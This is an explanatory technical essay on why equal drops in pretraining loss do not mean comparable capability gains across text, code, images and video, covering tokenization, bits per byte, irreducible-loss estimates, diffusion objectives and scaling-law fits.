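# Why equal drops in loss mean different capability gains across text, code, images and video

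## What loss measures and what an equal drop could mean

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it by running a neural network over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting the network to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. Loss falls fairly regularly as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. The same method works on program code, images and video once they are split into sequences of pieces. But the same drop in loss can come with a large new ability in one kind of data and no noticeable change in another.

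### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens. In English text, most tokens are words or parts of words. Other languages usually need more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In an image, a token may be one colour value of one pixel.

Given the words "so long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's running example assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. If "all" came, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82; if "your" came, it is 1.90. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the training procedure then feeds the model the true token, whatever the model had predicted,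 and moves on to the next position. The cross-entropy loss is the average over all T positions:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln q(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here q is the model's probability. The unit of loss is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers judge a model by its loss on data held out of training, because a model can also lower its training loss by memorising.

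A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at every position has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats, which is exactly one bit. If more training raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.511 nats. The drop of 0.182 nats is the logarithm of 0.6/0.5, so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A model that went from 0.05 to 0.06 would show the same drop, although a token drawn from its predictions would still be wrong 94 times in 100. Small drops also compound over length. Raising the probability of each right token from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a whole passage of 100 tokens about 83 million times more probable. Because the loss is an average, a model that gives one right token a probability of 1 and the next 0.25 has the same loss as a model that gives both of them 0.5.

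Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. It is, loosely, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, and in the worked case it falls from 2 to 1.67. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the inverse of the probability of the text, normalised for length, and Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, which is the same quantity. Log-perplexity is therefore the loss, so a given percentage fall in perplexity always corresponds to the same drop in nats (0.105 for a 10% fall).

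Loss can also be read as a measure of compression, and this reading has become important in the policy debate. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the smallest number of bits in which anyone who has the model can store that token without error. Practical coding methods get within a couple of bits of this limit over a long sequence. The model in the worked case would need about 1,000 bits to store 1,000 tokens before its extra training and 737 bits after it. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that progress on compression is the main way in which surprising new capabilities emerge. That may well be right for text as a whole, but a bit saved on the grain of a photograph lowers the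 loss as much as a bit saved on the last step of a proof, even though people do not value them equally.

### The part that training can remove

Some of the surprise will remain however good the model is, because the data are partly random. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q the distribution that the model assigns. The expected loss is the average of −ln Q(x) when x comes from P. For any x,

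−ln Q(x) = −ln P(x) + ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

and averaging both sides over P gives

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the average surprise a predictor would still have if it knew the true probabilities. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, the extra surprise from using Q in place of P. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same.

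Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model puts the chance at 50%. The model's loss is 0.693 nats per toss. The coin's entropy is 0.673 nats, so the divergence is 0.020. A perfect model of the coin would therefore have a total loss only 3% lower than this one's.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, gave the two parts the names in use here. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on images, video, paired text and images, and mathematics problems. In each domain the loss followed the same form:

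L(C) = L_inf + (C0/C)^a

C is the compute spent on training. The constant L_inf is the irreducible loss, and the term that shrinks as C grows is the reducible loss. C0 is the compute at which the reducible loss equals one nat, and a is the scaling exponent. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−a). If a is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes 1,024 times the compute.

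Henighan and colleagues propose interpreting L_inf as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the KL divergence. But L_inf comes from fitting a curve to a limited range of models, and they acknowledge that it equals the entropy only if an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the data exactly. For natural language, they could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy, even with results from GPT-3, the largest language model available to them. Any model does give an upper bound, because its expected loss is at least the entropy. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used a simple model that predicted each word from the two before it and obtained a bound of 1.75 bits per character. They hoped that others would keep lowering it.

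The floor also depends on how much context the model can use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it, which falls as n grows. It then estimates how much of that context a model can use after training on D tokens. Correlations between tokens fade with distance, roughly as n^(−b), while the sampling noise in the corpus shrinks as D^(−1/2). A correlation helps only if it exceeds the noise, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2b)). If the entropy approaches its floor as n^(−g), the reducible loss should then fall as D^(−g/(2b)). The paper measures b and g in two English corpora, one of machine-written children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely match those of the trained models.

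The models were small, and the result applies when the amount of data is the bottleneck, rather than compute or model size. Still, it gives a reason to think the exponent reflects the structure of the data. The entropy exponent g differed between the two corpora (0.325 for the stories, 0.265 for Wikipedia), and there is no obvious reason why pixels or video frames should share either value.

### Compute, and the stages of training

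The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Henighan and colleagues approximate the total for a training run as 6 × N × E, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and E is the number of tokens processed. For each token, the pass that makes the prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The pass that works out the corrections takes about twice as many, which brings the total to 6. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by this formula.

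This accounting, like the scaling law, applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a correct solution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. But according to Kaplan, that stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

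A downstream task tests a model on something other than its pretraining objective. A common example is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model still answers by predicting tokens. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, for example, a model trained on a lot of text should give "Charles" a high probability as the next token. But the task score depends on a few such tokens, while the loss averages over every token. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that scaling laws have traditionally predicted proxies such as pretraining loss, because researchers thought task scores too unreliable to forecast. They instead keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and fit the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks directly to the training budget.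 A simple power law describes the relationship well.

### Three meanings of "equal drop"

The same drop in loss for a text model and an image model could mean the same number of nats, the same fraction of the reducible loss, or the drop produced by the same multiple of compute. Two hypothetical kinds of data show how much these can differ. For data A, the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token, of which 0.4 is reducible, and the scaling exponent is 0.05. For data B, the loss is 3.0 nats per token, of which 0.1 is reducible, and the scaling exponent is 0.15.

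| What "equal" means | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats per token | 12.5% of the reducible loss, at 14 times the compute | 50% of the reducible loss, at 102 times the compute |
| 20% of the reducible loss | 0.08 nats, at 87 times the compute | 0.02 nats, at 4.4 times the compute |
| 10 times the compute | 0.043 nats, 11% of the reducible loss | 0.029 nats, 29% of the reducible loss |

Whether A or B is harder to improve on depends on which row of the table you compare. Lowering the loss by 0.05 nats takes far more compute on B, but removing a fifth of the reducible loss takes far more on A. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by more nats on A but removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss on B. No amount of compute can lower the loss on B by 0.2 nats.

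Counting in nats requires only a test set, not a fitted curve. Its weakness is that loss is measured per token, and Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that tokenize text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them better at predicting the text.

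Fractions of the reducible loss avoid this problem, because cutting the same data into more tokens shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. But they depend on the estimated floor, L_inf. If the true floor for data A were 1.7 nats instead of 1.6, a drop of 0.05 nats would be 17% of the reducible loss, not 12.5%. The fraction can't be credibly calculated without a credible floor, which Henighan and colleagues did not find for language.

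A multiple of compute requires neither a common token nor a floor, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But C0 and the exponent describe one way of training, and better methods reach the same loss with less compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of the model evaluator METR who regards such efficiency gains as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

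The choice has practical consequences because lawmakers have set thresholds for advanced AI models in training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such efforts in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China are largely based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced capabilities. AI companies have begun to debate limits set in loss, which Pachocki proposed in November 2026 and Kaplan has reservations about. A model can cross one kind of limit without crossing the other, because a limit in FLOP depends on the compute used to train the model, while a limit in loss depends on how well it predicts.

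## Units: what is being predicted in text, code, images and video

Loss per token depends on how a model's designers define a token. For text, that choice changes the loss figure but keeps all of the text, while for images and video it can also discard part of the data before the loss is measured. Many image and video models also train on squared errors instead of the logarithm of a probability.

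### Text and code

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict because it covers more text.

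Suppose two models predict a 12,000-byte English text equally well, each with a total loss of 2,700 nats, or 0.225 nats per byte. The first model's tokens average 4 bytes, so the text is 3,000 tokens long and the loss is 0.90 nats per token. The second model's tokens average 3 bytes, so the text is 4,000 tokens long and the loss is 0.675 nats per token, a quarter lower even though the predictions are equally good. Equal drops in loss per token also differ in size. A drop of 0.05 nats per token reduces the total loss on this text by 150 nats for the first model and 200 for the second. Davidmanheim's objection to comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rests on this arithmetic.

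The usual remedy is to convert the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2

Both models in the example come out at 0.325. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) explains that the conversion is sound because the byte count depends only on the raw text, whichever tokenizer is used. The ratio of tokens to bytes must be measured on the same text as the loss, since it varies with language and subject.

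Rankings by loss can reverse when the unit of measurement changes. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compares ways of writing molecules as strings of characters. The notation SELFIES has the lowest loss per token, but it uses about 155 tokens per molecule, against 47 for the older notation SMILES, and its loss per molecule is higher. Byte-pair encoding shortens SMILES to 25 tokens per molecule. This raises the loss per token, but in models with 32 million parameters the loss per molecule is 46.4 bits, lower than with one token per atom.

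A small error remains after the conversion. The same text can be tokenized in many ways ("going" might be one token, or "go" followed by "ing"), and a model gives some probability to each. The reported loss counts only the tokenizer's default tokenization, so it is slightly higher than the model's actual loss on the text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) estimates the gap by sampling 30 tokenizations of each passage.

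*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the tokenizer affects loss even when the model has learned nothing. An untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln V per token, which is 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 5.5 nats for the 256 single bytes. These models still score differently after their losses are converted to bits per byte. On English web text, the untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 scores best. The best size is 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, with code and French in between. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two published tokenizers built by different algorithms differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. This happens because BPE builds its vocabulary from common strings, so even a random choice among its tokens favours ordinary text.

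Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can avoid this without giving up another desirable property. Ideally, only the true distribution would get the best expected score, two models that give every text the same probability would get the same score, and untrained models would tie. Whenever two tokenizers give untrained models different predictions, no measure can have all three properties. Bits per byte does not make untrained models tie, so part of a model's score is due to its tokenizer. That seems the right choice if the question is how compactly a tokenizer and model together encode a text.

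When only the tokenizer changes, a lower figure in bits per byte also doesn't necessarily mean better task scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 models that had 24 layers each and were trained on the same documents, but with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's own text and the score on that benchmark was −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two coding tests, and 0.02 for a test of grammar. These scores varied between tokenizers by only 1.2 to 2.4 times their run-to-run noise, so a strong correlation was very unlikely to appear, and we can infer little about models of very different sizes. The correlation is also weak because accuracy ignores part of the loss. On a multiple-choice test, the loss on the right answer depends partly on whether the model expects an answer in that form at all, and partly on whether it picks the right option.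 In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the part due to form, which doesn't count towards accuracy.

Bits per byte measures code and prose in the same unit, but their bytes are not equivalent. Many of the bytes in a program are indentation, brackets and repeated names, which a model can predict almost perfectly. The validation set in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents, including books, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and source code. An average over such a mixture can fall because the model has improved at prose, code or both. Bits per byte also depends on the language. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a letter in English, two in Russian and three in Hindi, so the same surprise per letter gives fewer bits per byte in Hindi.

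### Raw pixels and image codes

The most direct way to turn an image into tokens is to list the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each from 0 to 255, as Henighan and colleagues did. A 32×32 colour image then becomes 3,072 tokens. If loss drops by 0.01 nats per token, the total drop is about 31 nats, and the whole image becomes about 22 trillion times more probable under the model. The same drop per token over a 20-token sentence totals 0.2 nats and makes the sentence 22% more probable.

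Even models trained on raw pixels can differ in what they count as one token. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats each whole pixel as one token, so its 32×32 images have 1,024 tokens. A drop of 0.01 nats per token is then about 10 nats per image.

Even a 128×128 image requires 16,384 predictions with Yan and colleagues' method, so many image models predict learned codes instead of pixels. *When Worse is Better* (2024) describes the standard two-stage procedure. In the first stage, developers train an encoder that turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list, the codebook. This is vector quantization (VQ), and the positions in the list are the VQ codes. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from these codes. In the second stage, a transformer learns to predict the codes one after another, with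 the same cross-entropy loss as for text.

The rebuilt image is only an approximation. Since the codes follow from the image, its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(image) = H(codes) + H(image | codes)

The last term is the surprise that remains in the image once the codes are known. It covers the detail the encoder discarded and is not part of the loss.

Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64×64 images both as a 16×16 grid of codes from a codebook of 4,096 entries and as a 32×32 grid from a codebook of 1,024. The estimated irreducible loss was 1,047 nats per image with the smaller grid and 3,246 with the larger. The table lists these results beside those for their pixel and video models.

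| What the model predicts | Tokens | Irreducible loss, nats per token | Irreducible loss, nats per image or clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 image, colour values | 192 | 3.13 | 602 |
| 16×16 image, colour values | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32×32 image, colour values | 3,072 | 2.21 | 6,806 |
| 64×64 image, 16×16 codes | 256 | 4.09 | 1,047 |
| 64×64 image, 32×32 codes | 1,024 | 3.17 | 3,246 |
| 16 video frames of 64×64, 16×16 codes each | 4,096 | 0.95 | about 3,900 |

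The photographs were the same, so they cannot explain the threefold gap between the two codings. A 64×64 colour image is 12,288 bytes, but the smaller grid can hold at most 384 bytes and the larger one 1,280, so each entropy estimate covers only what its encoder kept. Per token, the order reverses and the smaller grid looks harder to predict. The pixel models show a similar reversal as resolution rises. Their loss per token falls, presumably because neighbouring pixels become more alike, while their loss per image rises more than tenfold.

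For video, the frame rate matters too. The clips in the table have a loss of about 243 nats per frame, less than a quarter of the loss for a still image under the same coding. Much of the gap probably arises because each frame resembles the one before it, though the videos and photographs are also different data. Henighan and colleagues found a much higher loss on the first frame of a clip than on the rest. Filming the same scene at twice the frame rate would make neighbouring frames more alike, which should lower the loss per frame.

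The loss can change even when the images, encoder, codebook and decoder stay fixed. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, changed only the rule that picks the codes. The usual rule picks the codebook entry nearest to each vector. Theirs searches for a sequence of codes that rebuilds the image well and that an existing model can predict well, with an adjustable weight on predictability. They trained the same generator on each set of codes for 100 classes of photographs and scored its output by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

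With a small weight on predictability, the generator reached a loss of 12.09 bits per token and an FID of 10.90. Tripling the weight cut the loss by 0.74 bits per token, or 189 bits per image, to 11.35 bits per token. The pictures got slightly worse, with an FID of 11.36, because part of the drop in loss came from choosing codes that were easier to guess. Aiming only for faithful reconstruction, instead of using the usual rule, raised the loss from 12.22 to 12.66 bits per token but improved the FID from 12.05 to 11.54.

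### Diffusion and flow matching

Vector quantization loses substantially more of an image than an encoder that keeps continuous values, according to *Frequency Autoregressive Image Generation with Continuous Tokens* (2025). But cross-entropy needs a list of possible tokens to spread probability over, and continuous values have no such list. Diffusion models get round this by learning to remove noise. Training takes an image x, or the continuous vectors that an encoder makes from it, and mixes in random noise ε:

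z = αx + σε

The network receives z and the noise level and estimates ε. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, averaged over images and noise levels. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Flow matching is similar, but the network estimates the direction from the noise to the image, again with a squared error.

Squared error depends on the scale of the vectors and on which noise levels are used most often in training, and it is not measured in nats. Even a perfect model would have some error, because the exact noise added to an image can't be determined from the noisy image.

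There is a route back to probability. For a diffusion model, one can compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that the logarithm of the image's probability cannot fall below. With its sign reversed, it is an upper bound on the model's loss in nats. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, show that the common diffusion losses all have the form

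L_w = ½ ∫ w(λ) × E‖estimated noise − true noise‖² dλ

where λ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and w(λ) is the weight on that noise level. If w is 1 everywhere, L_w equals the negative ELBO up to a constant that does not depend on the network.

Most training methods use other weights, because these have tended to give better-looking images. To see what such a loss measures, let t run from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and let B(t) be the upper bound, up to a constant, on the loss in nats for images with noise of level t. Integration by parts gives

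L_w = ∫ (dw/dt) × B(t) dt + w(clean) × B(0) + constant

If the weight never falls as the noise increases (dw/dt ≥ 0), L_w is a weighted average of bounds, so it bounds the loss on images with noise added, averaged over noise levels. If the weight falls anywhere, some of the bounds enter with a minus sign and L_w is no longer an average of bounds. Plain flow matching along straight paths meets the condition that the weight never falls. The widely used noise-prediction loss with a "cosine" schedule fails it because its weight peaks where signal and noise are equal. EDM, another popular method, also fails it.

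Even a loss that meets the condition gives little information about clean images. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, in restating the proof, that the weight on the clean image is very small by construction. The bound can also tighten without any improvement in the probabilities. If x is the output of an encoder, the bound applies to that output, not the pixels. For continuous values, the loss in nats also depends on scale. Doubling every value adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per dimension without making the predictions worse. This does not affect comparisons between models that use the same vectors at the same scale.

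Losses can be hard to compare even within text, because some language models now use diffusion. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that papers give only a bound on the loss for many of these models, but the exact loss for ordinary language models, and that papers use different units. *DUEL* (2026) compares such bounds with exact likelihoods in models that share an architecture and training setup and differ only in their objective. A worse figure also may not mean a worse model. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one type of diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters beat an ordinary language model on school mathematics despite a worse perplexity.

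### Adding a text loss to an image loss

Models that handle both text and images need a single number to minimise, so their designers have to set an exchange rate between the two losses. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one network on text, images and video, with cross-entropy for text and flow matching for the visual data:

L = 1.0 × L_text + 3.0 × L_flow

They describe the weights as "chosen to stabilize joint training". One of their models had a loss of 2.69 nats per token on held-out text (a perplexity of 14.8) and a held-out diffusion loss of 0.484. The weighted sum of these losses is 4.15. A fall of 0.03 in that total could come from a fall of 0.03 nats per token on text or 0.01 in squared error on images, and a reader cannot tell which from the total alone.

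Tong and colleagues build on the setup in *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which gave the image loss a weight of 5 after preliminary experiments. With that weight, the same held-out losses would add up to about 5.1 without any change in the model. The image loss also depends on the encoder. Tong and colleagues tried several, and squared errors measured in different encoders' vectors are not comparable.

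Hand-set weights can matter even when both losses are in nats. Henighan and colleagues trained models on 32×32 images with 128-token captions, and minimised nine times the mean loss per colour value plus the mean loss per caption token. They used 9 because it gave good results in a scan of possible weights. Minimising the total surprise of an image and its caption would require a ratio of 24 to 1, because each image has 3,072 colour values and each caption has 128 tokens.

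### Which conversions hold

Loss can be rescaled from one unit to another as long as the data stay the same. Nats can be converted to bits, loss per token to loss per byte of the same text, and loss per colour value to loss per image. Two language models with different tokenizers can therefore be compared on the same test set, though the result includes any advantage from the tokenizer. Two image models can be compared in nats if they predict the same codes.

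Comparing models that use different codes requires adding the information needed to restore the image exactly from each set of codes, H(image | codes). Estimating this term takes another model, which has its own errors. A diffusion loss converts only to a bound, and only if the weights, the constant and the scale of the data are known. A weighted sum of text loss and squared error can't be converted, so the two parts have to be reported separately.

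Even with valid unit conversions, we still have to choose what to measure loss per, because no particular number of photographs naturally equals one essay. Measuring per token doesn't solve this problem. Yan and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best results come from training on over 400 tokens per parameter for raw pixels, compared with about 20 for text. They attribute the difference to how little a single pixel conveys, since a pixel of a given colour could belong to a cat, a car or the sky, while the word "cat" implies an animal with fur and whiskers.

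## Can reducible loss be compared across modalities?

Text, images and video have no natural unit in common, but fractions of the reducible loss might still put them on one scale. These fractions are accurate only if the estimate of the irreducible loss is accurate. The fitted value of the irreducible loss often changes with the model or the training data, although the true entropy of the test data would not.

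### The 2020 fits

For each kind of data, Henighan and colleagues fitted their formula to the lowest losses that models of various sizes reached at each level of compute. They used about 100 million web photographs, about 100 hours of video, and mathematics problems from a program that could generate as many as they needed. For mathematics, only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss. The language results came from GPT-3. With C in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) and loss in nats per token, the fits were:

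language: L = (C / 3.47×10^8)^(−0.048)

32×32 images: L = 2.21 + (C / 3.6×10^(−9))^(−0.10)

video codes: L = 0.95 + (C / 2.2×10^(−5))^(−0.14)

mathematics: L = 0.14 + (C / 1.4×10^(−5))^(−0.17)

The table shows the values these formulas imply for a model trained with 1 petaflop-day. The "fitted term" is the part that shrinks as compute increases.

| | Loss | Fitted term | Compute needed for a further drop of 0.05 nats | Fitted term left after ten times the compute |
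|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 2.57 | 2.57 | 1.5 times | 90% |
| 32×32 images | 2.35 | 0.143 | 74 times | 79% |
| Video codes | 1.17 | 0.223 | 6 times | 72% |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 0.150 | 11 times | 68% |

Lowering the loss by 0.05 nats per token takes a 74-fold increase in scale for images and a 1.5-fold increase for language. But that drop is 35% of the fitted term for images and only 2% for language. By the measure in the last column, images improve faster than language.

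That last comparison is not fair either, because the language fit has no constant for irreducible loss, so its fitted term includes both reducible and irreducible loss. Suppose 1.7 of the 2.57 nats were irreducible. The curve predicts that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.27 nats, which would leave 0.60 of the 0.87 reducible nats, or 69%. Language would move from the slowest of the four to almost the fastest without any change in the measured losses.

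The rate of improvement also depends on image resolution. For the same photographs at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, the power laws relating reducible loss to compute had exponents of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10, so ten times the compute leaves 65%, 69% and 79% of the reducible loss. The amount of reducible loss differs even more. At 1 petaflop-day, the power laws give about 4 nats per 8×8 image and 440 per 32×32 image. By the same formula, reducing the loss for 32×32 images to 1 reducible nat per image would take 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days.

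The 8×8 images are the best case for this approach because the models came so close to the estimated floor that estimating the constant took little extrapolation, and the power law still held. Henighan and colleagues also tracked the loss on a thousand individual 32×32 images and found that each followed a power law plus a constant, as the average did. This suggests that the formula describes something real about training rather than an artifact of averaging. Even so, a small remaining loss may matter, since image classifiers built from these models kept improving as the loss approached its floor.

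### Why the constant is hard to pin down

For ordinary text and full-size photographs, no model is known to be near the floor, so the constant comes from extending a curve beyond its last point. Very different constants can fit the same points. Consider two curves, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest training run:

L = 1.70 + 0.80 × C^(−0.100)

L = 1.85 + 0.65 × C^(−0.1315)

The two curves never differ by more than 0.006 nats as compute grows a hundredfold, a difference that would be easy to miss in real measurements. Both reach a loss of 2.20 at the end of that range, but 0.50 nats are still reducible on the first curve and only 0.35 on the second. The curves look almost the same because the second has a higher floor, but its reducible loss shrinks proportionally faster.

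Real data have the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for formulas that matched them at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure returns. Far beyond the data, these formulas' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, two formulas with fitting errors provably within 1% of the minimum still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose computing the whole range of predictions that near-optimal fits allow.

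Reading the constant as an entropy also assumes that models could become perfect. Mathematics is a rare domain where this can be checked, because a well-posed problem has a fixed answer, so the answer's entropy given the question should be essentially zero. Henighan and colleagues obtained a constant of 0.28 nats when they fitted loss against model size and 0.14 against compute. These can't both be floors, since the compute curve drops below 0.28 at about 1.5 petaflop-days. Henighan and colleagues suggest that the compute fit may have been distorted by weight decay, a training setting that tends to hurt performance early in training and help later. A more basic reason not to expect zero is that the test problems were harder than the training problems, and even unlimited practice on easier problems might not produce a perfect solver of harder ones.

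In the other domains the two constants agreed to within about 0.1 nats, but even a gap that small can change the reducible loss substantially. For photographs encoded as a 16×16 grid of codes, the compute fit gave a constant of 4.09 and a reducible loss of only 0.21 nats at 1 petaflop-day. Using the other constant, 3.99, would increase that reducible loss by almost half.

A curve may also flatten because some part of the system has stopped growing. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the sizes of the two parts of a model that describes images, a visual encoder and a language model. With the language model held at one size, enlarging the encoder from 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less and less, and beyond a certain size by almost nothing. Enlarging the language model kept lowering the loss. Someone who had scaled only the encoder could easily have mistaken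 the plateau for the irreducible loss of the captions.

### Estimates for text since 2020

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave text the constant that the 2020 fit lacked. They trained over 400 language models and separated the effect of model size from that of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss, estimated at 1.69 nats per token. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

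Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original losses, so they recovered them from the colours of the points in a published chart, to a precision of about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to 240 of these runs gave a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The complete formulas are:

Hoffmann: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

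Besiroglu: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The discrepancy arose mainly because the original team averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the optimizer stop too early, as they later confirmed. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

A difference of 0.12 nats between floors is small compared with a weak model's loss, but not compared with a strong model's reducible loss.

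| Measured loss | Reducible, floor 1.69 | Reducible, floor 1.82 | A further drop of 0.05 nats, as a share of the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 6% or 7% |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 16% or 27% |
| 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 24% or 60% |

The error in the floor stays the same while the reducible loss shrinks, so the fraction is least reliable for the best models, which are the ones regulators care about. At a loss of 1.9, raising or lowering the newer floor by just its standard error of 0.03 nats changes the reducible loss from 0.08 to 0.05 or 0.11.

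Both versions change the comparison with images. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula implies that the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The exponent is 0.155 with the Hoffmann values and 0.178 with the Besiroglu values, so ten times the compute leaves 70% or 66% of the reducible loss. The 2020 language fit gave 90%. Most of this difference comes from subtracting a constant. With a constant subtracted, the reducible loss falls faster with compute for text than for the 32×32 images or video codes of 2020, though the studies used different data and training methods.

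Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data has held up better than its estimate of the irreducible loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the method in various ways and concluded that the advice still holds. The advice can survive an error in the estimate because irreducible loss is a constant, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't change which division gives the lowest loss. A developer can therefore plan a training run well without knowing how much of the loss is reducible.

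*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on publicly released models. It extrapolates to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte when models see up to 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss under these conditions was 0.638, from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. To test how much the floor matters, the study also uses 0.638 as the floor, which halves the reducible loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (total loss 0.682) from 0.089 to 0.044. Both floors apply only to contexts of up to 512 bytes.

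The entropy of language is also hard to estimate directly, without a scaling law. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), direct estimates converge so slowly as the text grows that researchers can't tell whether they are seeing the long-run behaviour or an effect of limited length. The prospects are better for short contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues found that different types of model converged on the same curve of loss against context length as training data grew, as one would expect if the curve is a property of the text.

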